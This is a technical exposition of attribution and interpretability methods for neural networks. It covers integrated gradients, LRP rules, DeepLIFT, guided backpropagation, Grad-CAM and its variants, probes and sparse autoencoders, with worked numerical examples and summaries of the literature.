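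A computer approximates the integral with an average over m points, and completeness is a useful check on whether m is large enough. At (1, 1, 1), 20 equally spaced points give 0.45 each for x1 and x2, for a total of 0.9 instead of 1. With 50 points, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise adding points until the total is right. Sarpong and Commey list both the plain gradient and integrated gradients with too few points among the methods that can miss important features.

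Completeness fixes the total of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. If the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) raised x1 first and x2 afterwards, x1 would get all the credit and the total would still be 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on the grounds that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. This is a good reason to prefer it to other paths, but it does not make the points on the line realistic inputs. For a photograph with a black baseline, these points are darkened copies of the photograph, and if the classifier is already certain at half brightness, the rest of the path adds almost nothing to the attributions.

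The choice of baseline can affect integrated gradients as much as it affects occlusion. The earlier detector computes ReLU(bright − dark). For a dark patch of 0.1 and a bright one of 0.9, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the dark patch −0.1 and the bright patch 0.9. The scores become 0.4 and 0.4 with a grey baseline, and 0.9 and −0.1 with a white one. All three pairs add up to 0.8, so they all pass the completeness check despite their differences. As with occlusion, a pixel that has the baseline's colour scores zero.

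Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. The score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attribution would partly describe the baseline. An image of random noise meets the second condition as well as a black one does, but Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black partly for visual reasons, since it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

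### The same function, different attributions

Gradients depend only on the function that a network computes. LRP and DeepLIFT work through the network layer by layer, so their results can depend on how the network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

A = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )

B = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )

The two have the same output for every input. They differ inside only when x1 is below 1, and then both outputs are zero. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1 and the scores for x1 and x2 are:

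| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, ε-rule, constants get no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, ε-rule, constants get their share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

DeepLIFT fails because the chain rule does not hold for average slopes. In network A, the average slope is 0.5 for the outer ReLU and 1 for the inner one, so x1 scores 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. In network B, the average slope is 1 for the outer ReLU and 2/3 for the inner one, so x1 scores 3 × 1 × 2/3 = 2.

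For LRP, the result depends on the rule and how it treats the constant −1. If the ε-rule assigns a share of the relevance to the constant, both networks get the same scores, but the input scores add up to 2 while the output is 1. If it assigns none, the input scores add up to the output, but the two networks get different scores. The z⁺-rule gives the same scores for A and B but fails for another pair of equivalent networks. For inputs of zero or more, x1 + x2 equals ReLU(2x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1), but at (1, 1) the z⁺-rule gives scores of 1 and 1 for the first form and 1.33 and 0.67 for the second.

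How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can end at either set of weights by chance, and an auditor who asks which inputs a decision depends on should not get different answers for that reason. The difference is less of a problem for a researcher studying how one particular network computes its output, because A and B compute it differently.

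### Backward rules that lose the output

Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures in which the object is easy to recognise. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the pictures are sharp because the method partly reconstructs the input image.

Their proof concerns a network with one layer of random filters and random output weights. A filter w is on for an image patch p if it points roughly in the patch's direction, that is, if w · p is positive. Averaged over many random filters with standard deviation c, the ones that are on add up to a copy of the patch:

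E[ w if w · p > 0, otherwise 0 ] = c / √(2π) × p / ‖p‖.

Guided backpropagation keeps only filters with positive output weights, so the copies of the image they carry add up and the image reappears. The plain gradient also includes filters with negative weights, which on average cancel the positive ones and leave only noise. Small filters help because a small patch takes fewer filters to reconstruct. In experiments, a convolutional network with 64 random filters gave a clearer picture of a tabby cat than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though neither network had learned anything about cats.

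In a trained network, the filters suppress patches without edges or other learned patterns, so the guided map is a filtered version of the image. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the classifier VGG-16 called it a "busby", a fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but the guided map hardly at all. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, gradient maps for two random classes also differed far more than guided maps did. The theory is weaker for trained networks than for random ones because it assumes that all units in the first fully connected layer send back nearly the same picture, and the support shown for this is that two units have similar weight distributions. The experiments are still consistent with the theory. A guided map may show which patterns the early layers pass on, but it is poor evidence of why the network chose one class over another.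 *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly interprets such maps as representing the input information that the decision used, rather than scoring the inputs.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause for the same weakness in LRP's z⁺-rule. The rule passes down only positive shares, and repeated mixing by positive shares wipes out differences. Suppose each layer has two units. Unit 1 passes 70 per cent of its relevance to unit 1 below and 30 per cent to unit 2, while unit 2 passes down 40 and 60 per cent. Let the relevance for "cat" start in unit 1 and the relevance for "dog" in unit 2:

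| Layers passed | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 |
| 1 | 70, 30 | 40, 60 |
| 2 | 61, 39 | 52, 48 |
| 5 | 57, 43 | 57, 43 |

After five layers, the explanations for cat and dog are the same to the nearest per cent. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a product of such non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which produces the same pattern for every input, apart from its scale. If some shares are negative, the difference between the two explanations can persist or grow.

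Sixt and colleagues then sent random relevance vectors backwards through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each, and measured how similar the results became. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified methods. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that doesn't favour positive contributions. LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT did better because it lets positive and negative signals influence each other. When they removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

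### Choosing rules layer by layer

LRP's developers do not recommend the z⁺-rule for every layer. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019), Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues proposed a composite that uses the ε-rule in the final fully connected layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried similar combinations. These combinations preserve class information through the last layers, where the network separates classes such as cat and dog.

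Sixt and colleagues found that the composite only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, the maps did respond to the later layers, but mainly by becoming stronger or weaker in whole areas, while the fine detail in each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the convergence remained. The composite may therefore be adequate for identifying which of two animals a network relied on, but not which part of the animal.

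In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied to critics who had rejected guided backpropagation and LRP because their maps change little when the later layers are randomized. They argue that such tests reward noisy maps. When they replaced image patches with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants predicted the effect on the output much better than the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. This is a serious argument against discarding the maps altogether, but it does not answer the objection about cat and dog, because on a photograph with one object, a map that marks the object for every class can do well on this test.

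Binder and colleagues use a newer combination of rules for VGG-16, in which γ falls from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers and the fully connected layers use the ε-rule with ε = 0. The γ-rule keeps some negative shares, so the convergence proof does not apply to it. But negative shares do not guarantee that a rule avoids convergence, because the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also has them and still converged in experiments by Sixt and colleagues.

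Users have to choose among these options, and the best choice can differ between networks. The developers' tutorial, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), reports that α = 2 with β = 1 worked well on one image classifier, CaffeNet, while α = 1 with β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says that users must adjust the settings to each dataset, and *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for them. Someone who picks the rule that gives the most sensible picture is selecting for plausibility.

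It is easier to choose a propagation rule well when the correct explanation is known. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared rules on networks trained to find planted patterns in graphs. For structured patterns, the ε-rule and the γ-rule put about 93 to 98 per cent of the relevance on the right nodes, clearly more than the αβ-rule and the z⁺-rule. When the signal was sparse, every rule put only 17 to 23 per cent there. This ranking may not carry over to image classifiers, for which developers have mostly favoured the γ-rule and the αβ-rule.

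### What had to change for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply quantities that both depend on the input. In an attention layer, each position in the text receives a weighted average of information from other positions, and the network computes those weights from the same text. Many models also contain gates, which multiply one signal by another. For example, if y = x1 × x2 and the input is (2, 3), then y is 6, but gradient × input gives 2 × 3 = 6 to x1 and 3 × 2 = 6 to x2, for a total of 12, twice the output.

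Normalization layers make gradient × input lose relevance. They subtract the mean of a set of activations and divide by the standard deviation, so multiplying every activation by the same positive number doesn't change the output. The gradient × input scores for any function with this property add up to zero. For example, the activations (3, 1) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become (1, −1). Every other pair whose first value is larger gives the same output, so the gradient is zero and both activations get a score of zero.

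Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, collect the LRP rules that deal with these cases. Most of them treat one part of the calculation as a constant during the backward pass:

| Component | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Normalization | Hold the standard deviation constant |
| Gate | Give each of the two factors half of the relevance |
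| Smooth activation function | Use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope |
| Linear layer | Use the ε-rule or the γ-rule |

With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first normalized value in the example is 0.5 × x1 − 0.5 × x2. The two activations then score 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct value of 1. In the gate example, each factor scores 3.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the ε-rule works well for the linear layers of text models, while convolutional image models do better with the αβ-rule or the γ-rule. The ε-rule lets negative relevance through, so Sixt and colleagues' convergence proof for the z⁺-rule does not cover its use on language models.

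Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the rules to scores for internal components. On GPT-2 Large, their estimates for one type of layer correlated at 0.956 with the measured effects of replacing activations, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients. DeepLIFT has no such fix in its basic form, and Ancona and colleagues showed that it loses completeness when a network multiplies two signals. Integrated gradients keeps completeness in a transformer without new rules, but it needs many passes and a baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing each word's numerical vector with zeros. No real text corresponds to that input, but they found that it works well as a baseline, which they explain by saying that unimportant words tend to have small vectors.

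Holding the attention weights constant also means that the rule ignores a token's effect on those weights. For example, a good model completes "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" with "Anna", because the second "Ben" indicates which name not to repeat. If the second "Ben" has this effect by shifting attention from the first "Ben" to "Anna", the rule gives it no relevance for that shift, even though the shift determines the answer.

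## How activation methods work and where they fail

Activation methods use the values at an internal layer, whereas most saliency methods carry a signal from the output back through every layer to the pixels. In an image classifier, developers usually pick the last convolutional layer. *Grad-CAM* justifies this choice as a compromise, because earlier layers respond to simpler patterns and the fully connected layers that often follow discard information about where in the image a pattern was.

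This section covers class activation maps first because they start from a particular output, unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, which are the activation methods for language models.

### Six ways to weight a feature map

Let Ak(i, j) be the activation of feature map k at row i and column j, y the logit of the class and gk(i, j) the gradient of y with respect to that activation. Z is the number of positions in the map. As Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, point out, most of these methods share one formula:

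L(i, j) = ReLU( sum over k of wk × Ak(i, j) ).

The ReLU removes locations that count against the class. The methods differ in the weights wk, and Layer-CAM gives each location its own weight.

| Method | Weight | Source of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | wk = weight of map k in the final layer | Classifier |
| Grad-CAM | wk = (1/Z) × sum of gk(i, j) | Gradients |
| Grad-CAM++ | wk = sum of αk(i, j) × ReLU(gk(i, j)) | Gradients |
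| Layer-CAM | wk(i, j) = ReLU(gk(i, j)) | Gradients |
| Score-CAM | wk = softmax of f(x × Hk) − f(x′) | Masked images |
| Ablation-CAM | wk = (y − y without map k) / y | Removed feature maps |

CAM needs a network that averages each feature map to a single number and feeds these averages into one final layer. The logit is then, apart from a constant,

y = sum over k of wk × (1/Z) × sum over i, j of Ak(i, j).

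Swapping the two sums shows that y is the average over all positions of the sum over k of wk × Ak(i, j), which is the CAM score before the ReLU. The map therefore splits the logit exactly among the positions. Networks without this averaging step need new final layers and retraining, which can reduce accuracy. *Grad-CAM* reports an error rate of 30.4 per cent for the ordinary VGG-16 and 33.4 per cent for the version built for CAM.

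Grad-CAM needs no retraining because it replaces the classifier's weights with averaged gradients. In a CAM-type network, the gradient is wk/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM returns the CAM map up to a constant factor. It also works for any differentiable output, such as a word in an image caption. It takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass.

### Does Grad-CAM++ do what it promises?

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, worried that Grad-CAM neglects small objects. In their example, three feature maps with 80 positions each detect parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is 1 wherever a part appears. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part nearly vanishes from the heatmap although every position matters equally. The coefficients α are supposed to correct this. In the form that most software uses, they simplify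 to

αk(i, j) = 1 / [ 2 + gk(i, j) × (sum of all activations in map k) ],

and to zero where the gradient is zero. With activations and gradients of 1, the formula gives the three maps weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which is much more even than before. But if the gradients are 0.01, the second term in the denominator hardly matters, α is close to 1/2 everywhere, and the largest weight is again about seven times the smallest.

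In practice, Grad-CAM++ seems to give most positive gradients nearly equal weight. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed these weights, α, for 10,000 photographs on VGG-16 and found values close to 1/2, apart from outliers. In one typical photograph, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53. When α is nearly constant, Grad-CAM++ reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero, and the two produced nearly identical heatmaps. The outliers, which reached about −1.4 million and 560,000, are not useful weights either, because they arise when the denominator of α approaches zero.

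Lerma and Lucas also object to the derivation. It starts from one equation per class for many unknown coefficients, so there are infinitely many solutions. It then treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving αx = x² for α by differentiating both sides, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct α = x. I see no reason in these objections to think the heatmaps are worse than Grad-CAM's, but the improvement probably comes from dropping negative gradients.

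 Some software also drops them under the plain name "Grad-CAM", so two studies that report results for Grad-CAM may have run different methods.

### Weights from removal tests

Score-CAM weights feature maps without using gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and rescales its values to between 0 and 1 to make a mask. It then multiplies the image by the mask and measures how far the class score rises above that of a baseline image. A softmax converts these increases into weights that add up to 1.

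Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) motivate *Score-CAM* with a photograph in which Grad-CAM gave the largest of three weights to the feature map covering an animal's head. When they showed the network only the region that each map highlighted, the head raised the score least. They call this mismatch false confidence. The example is a single photograph, and a gradient doesn't measure how much a region raises the score when shown alone on a darkened image.

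Softmax weights are always positive, so a region that lowers the score still adds its feature map to the heatmap. If three masks change the score by 2, 0 and −2, their weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Activations that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so the weighted sum has no negative terms and the final ReLU has no effect. In another version of the method, Englebert and colleagues use the class probability of the masked image directly as the weight.

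Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures the relative drop in the score. This is occlusion applied to feature maps, and it misses redundant maps in the same way. The formula also counts a map's strength twice. Suppose a CAM-type network adds up the averages of two maps, 2 and 0.5, with equal classifier weights. CAM gives the maps equal weights. Removing each in turn lowers the score by 80 and 20 per cent, so Ablation-CAM gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which already reflect their activations, and then multiplies those weights by the activations again.

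Both methods must run the network once for each feature map, and VGG-16 has 512 in its last convolutional layer. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) reduces the number of runs by grouping similar maps. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), ReciproCAM instead perturbs positions within the feature maps and runs much faster than Score-CAM. Eigen-CAM, also in that review, uses the principal components of the activations, which are the patterns that account for most of their variation. It doesn't use gradients or class scores, so its map is the same for "cat" and "dog" and can't explain why the network preferred one of them.

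### One weight for a whole map

Suppose a layer has a single feature map with four positions, and the class score depends only on the top left one:

A = [[4, 0], [0, 4]], gradient = [[1, 0], [0, 0]].

Setting the top left activation to zero reduces the score from 4 to 0, while setting the bottom right one to zero leaves the score unchanged. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by the average gradient, 0.25, which gives the two positions equal credit. Layer-CAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and credits only the top left.

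| Method | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.1 | [[0.4, 0], [0, 0.4]] |
| Score-CAM | 1 | [[4, 0], [0, 4]] |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | [[4, 0], [0, 4]] |
| Layer-CAM | 1 at the top left, 0 elsewhere | [[4, 0], [0, 0]] |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use removal tests instead of gradients, but they have the same flaw. They still give each feature map a single weight, which can only scale the whole map.

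Averaging gradients can also hide the sign of an effect, as *MetaCAM* (2023) notes. If the gradient is 3 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 at the other two positions, the average is 0.5. Grad-CAM then highlights the bottom right even though activity there lowers the score. If the two nonzero gradients are 1 and −1 instead, the average is 0 and the heatmap is blank.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose a remedy that keeps the sign. HiResCAM gives each position the score

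L(i, j) = sum over k of gk(i, j) × Ak(i, j).

If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, the network computes the logit by adding these products and a bias term, so the scores sum to the logit minus the bias. Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee this, and on trained networks of this type its maps differed from the maps of these products. In networks that average each feature map before the fully connected layer, such as ResNets and DenseNets, the gradient is the same at every position in a map, so the two methods agree at the last convolutional layer.

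Layer-CAM loses the guarantee because it drops negative gradients. Suppose that at one position, two feature maps have activations of 3 and 2 and gradients of 1 and −2, so their contributions are 3 and −4. HiResCAM adds these to get −1, which the usual final ReLU turns into zero. Layer-CAM returns 3 and so highlights a position that lowers the score. Another variant, element-wise Grad-CAM, multiplies activations by gradients first and then drops the negative products. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) lists it separately from Layer-CAM, but the two methods give the same map when no activations are negative.

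HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In these networks, HiResCAM is gradient × input applied to the feature maps, and it fails in flat regions for the same reasons gradient × input does. Draelos and Carin say they know of no gradient method that both reliably distinguishes classes and guarantees the right locations for every convolutional network.

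### What a cell stands for

Even an exact map of the last convolutional layer describes only that layer. Reading it as a map of the photograph means assuming that each cell represents the image patch at the same position, and that the computation in earlier layers can be left unexplained.

On a 224-pixel image, VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a patch 16 pixels wide. But because of the network's earlier filters and pooling steps, the activation in a cell can depend on a square of 196 × 196 pixels, about three quarters of the image. Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to enlarge the map because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, since the pixels near the centre of the square usually have the most influence, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. A filter can copy the value to its left, and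 three such filters in a row at this resolution would shift the evidence by 48 pixels.

A heatmap centred on a dog shows that the evidence for "dog" was in the late-layer cells at that position. A leash or a lawn some distance away might have helped activate those cells, and the map would look the same.

Enlarging the map adds detail that the method never computed. The usual technique, bilinear interpolation, gradually blends the values of neighbouring cells across the pixels between their centres. On a 7 × 7 grid, where cells are 32 pixels wide, a single active cell becomes a patch 64 pixels wide that fades towards its edges. This step produces the rounded blobs of a typical heatmap, so their outlines are not evidence of any boundary the network computed.

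Software then usually rescales the map so that its highest value is 1, which removes information about how strong the evidence was. Wang and colleagues show a photograph to which VGG-16 assigned "bull mastiff" with a probability of 49.6 per cent and "tiger cat" with 0.2 per cent. Score-CAM marks the right animal for each label. This is evidence that it can separate classes, but someone who saw only the two heatmaps could not tell that the network had assigned almost no probability to the cat.

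### Sharper maps from earlier layers

Earlier layers have more cells, but *Grad-CAM* reports that its maps are much worse at separating classes there. This is probably in part because the method gives each feature map a single weight. A feature map that detects edges is active all over the image, and its weight applies equally to the edges of a dog and those of a fence.

*LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, weights each position separately to get usable maps from several layers, then combines them into a sharper map. But the gradients have to travel further back through the network, and Englebert and colleagues found that the combined maps contain some of the gradients' noise.

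Poly-CAM takes the detail from activations. It enlarges the last layer's map, divides each value in the previous layer's map by the average of its block, and multiplies the two maps. If a coarse cell has a score of 3 and the finer block beneath it contains [[0, 1], [1, 0]], the block becomes [[0, 2], [2, 0]] and the result is [[0, 6], [6, 0]]. The average stays at 3, and the earlier layer affects only how the score is distributed within the block. This assumes that the most active places in a block are the ones that mattered, and Grad-CAM makes the same kind of assumption about a whole feature map.

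Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the result of guided backpropagation. For a photograph labelled "tiger cat", Grad-CAM alone marks the cat, while the product shows the stripes. Since guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, the stripes may be visible just because they are in the photograph. Draelos and Carin cite tests in which Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights and Guided Grad-CAM still gave convincing pictures.

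### How to train a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the activations h of one layer and fits a classifier to them, usually a linear one:

p = softmax(W × h + b).

Training adjusts only W and b, not the network. It produces a direction in activation space along which the property varies, and an accuracy on new examples, which researchers often compare across layers. For a language model, the property might be a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true.

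A probe's high accuracy can come from what the layer encodes or from what the probe learns in training. A flexible probe with enough training data can learn the task on its own, using the activations only to identify the word. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tag 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. The network can't have learned random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

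They applied the test to part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. The figures for its first layer, in per cent, are:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags. But the second can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

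A low score from a restricted probe doesn't show that the information is absent from the layer. For example, if a layer contains two binary values and the property being probed is whether they differ, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, even though the two values completely determine the answer.

### Decodable information and used information

Control tasks test whether a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the representation. A highly selective probe may still read out something that no later layer uses. Control tasks therefore don't address the problem of x3 in the three-input network, where a probe recovered the input perfectly but the output didn't depend on it.

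In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations that the models started with. Training does little to remove information that does no harm, so a probe can find information that the task doesn't require.

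A probe's weights are also an unreliable guide to which units encode a signal. Suppose one unit carries a signal plus noise, h1 = s + n, and another carries only the noise, h2 = n. The best linear probe for s computes h1 − h2. It gives both units equally large weights, although h2 contains no information about s and only cancels the noise. Someone who ranked units by their probe weights would wrongly conclude that h2 encodes the signal.

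Researchers can test whether a probe's direction affects the model's output by changing the activations along that direction and measuring how the output changes. The probe then becomes part of a perturbation method.

### How to train a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only the property someone has labels for. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A standard one computes a long list of feature activations z from a layer's activations h, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

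z = ReLU(We × h + be)

ĥ = Wd × z + bd

Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of all zj).

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second keeps most features at zero. The list z is usually much longer than h. Each feature j has a direction dj, which is its column in Wd. The autoencoder adds zj times dj to ĥ. To name a feature, a researcher or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most and describes what they have in common.

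The penalty makes feature values too small. If an activation is 4 units long in the direction of one feature, training picks the feature value z that minimizes (4 − z)² + λz, which is 4 − λ/2 instead of 4. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest features instead of penalizing their size.

The sparsity penalty also affects which features appear. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "elephant" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about elephants activates both. Using a separate feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an elephant feature that includes "animal", along with an animal feature that does not activate for elephants. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*,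 found this pattern in features that seemed to detect a word's first letter but did not activate for certain words. An inactive feature is thus poor evidence that the model did not represent the property the feature is named after.

### What the rebuilt activations leave out

The autoencoder's training objective doesn't include the model's output. The objective rewards capturing the large components of h, whether or not later layers use them. If h = (10, 1) and the autoencoder returns (10, 0), it has captured 99 per cent of the squared length. But if later layers use only the second value, the autoencoder has lost all the information they use.

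A more relevant test is to replace h with ĥ and let the model continue. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this with a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. The model's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation in terms of these features therefore omits something that GPT-4 relies on, and the list of features does not show what it is.

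### Tests of autoencoder features in 2025 and 2026

Autoencoders can find readable features even in an untrained model, so such features are not a reliable sign of what a model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They scored the features with an automated procedure, in which a language model describes each feature and the experimenters check how well the description predicts where the feature activates. The scores were similar for the trained models and the random copies.

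Even a network with random weights turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" without the network having learned anything about days. A good interpretability score can therefore reflect the structure of the text. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but their scores need to be compared with those from a random network, much as a probe needs a control task.

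In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values instead of randomizing the model. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also built artificial activations from known features. On these, the autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. The artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, but the results confirm that an autoencoder can have low reconstruction error and still find mostly the wrong features.

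The features a sparse autoencoder finds can also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For one layer type in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only about 30 per cent of the features recurred. This makes it hard to argue that one autoencoder's list of features is the model's own inventory of concepts, although different lists might each describe part of that inventory correctly.

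*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on autoencoder features with probes trained on ordinary activations across 113 classification tasks. Some versions of the tasks had few examples or wrong labels, where a small set of meaningful features ought to help most. The autoencoder probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to a researcher's set of methods gave no consistent improvement over using ordinary probes alone. Autoencoders may still be useful for discovering properties nobody thought to label, which these tasks didn't measure.

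To turn a feature into an attribution, a researcher has to bring the output back in. A common estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the output's gradient along its direction:

aj = zj × (dj · ∂y/∂h).

This is the same product of activation and gradient that HiResCAM uses, but computed for features instead of feature maps. A feature that no later layer uses gets a score of zero, as h2 did in the three-input network.

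## When the families must agree and when they cannot

On some models, a perturbation method, a saliency method and an activation method must return the same attribution for every input. Simple algebra shows which models these are and what must change for the methods to differ.

### Linear and additive models

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w1 x1 + ... + wn xn.

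When occlusion sets xi to its baseline value xi′, the output falls by

ai = wi × (xi − xi′).

In a linear model, changing input i from its baseline bi to xi changes the output by wi(xi − bi), which is the input's occlusion score. The Shapley value is the same because this change doesn't depend on which other inputs were added earlier. Integrated gradients also gives the same score because the gradient is wi at every point on the path. Gradient × input gives wi × xi, which matches the other three if the baseline is zero.

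For f = 2x1 + 5x2 with the input (4, 1) and the baseline (1, 0), the first three methods return 6 and 5, while gradient × input returns 8 and 5. The plain gradient returns 2 and 5, which reverses the ranking even for this linear function.

Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients also agree on nonlinear models if the inputs do not interact, meaning that the output is a sum of single-input functions, f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn). All three methods then give input i the score fi(xi) − fi(xi′), where xi′ is its baseline value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for Shapley values and integrated gradients, and for occlusion it follows from the formula. For x1² + x2 at (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the scores are 9 and 1. Gradient × input returns 18 and 1 because it uses the slope of x1² at 3, and the curve is less steep between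 0 and 3.

### Networks that end in average pooling

Image classifiers are far from linear, but many of them, including ResNets, end in the linear stretch that CAM relies on. The logit is a constant b plus the average of each of the last feature maps Ak over its Z positions, multiplied by a weight wk. From the last feature maps to the logit, this is the linear model again, with every activation as an input and wk/Z as its weight. A position p then gets these scores:

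| Method | Score of position p |
|---|---|
| CAM | sum over k of wk × Ak(p) |
| Gradient × activation | (1/Z) × sum over k of wk × Ak(p) |
| Setting all activations at p to zero | (1/Z) × sum over k of wk × Ak(p) |

One method from each family thus produces the same map, up to the factor 1/Z. Grad-CAM also produces this map, but sets negative totals to zero.

For example, take two feature maps with four positions each, A1 = [[4, 2], [0, 0]] and A2 = [[0, 2], [0, 4]], classifier weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0. The logit is 1.5.

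| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, before clipping | 8 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Gradient × activation | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Removing the position | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer-CAM | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the bottom right position raises the logit to 2.5 and removing the bottom left one has no effect, but Grad-CAM leaves both blank. Layer-CAM, which drops negative gradients, also overstates the top right position.

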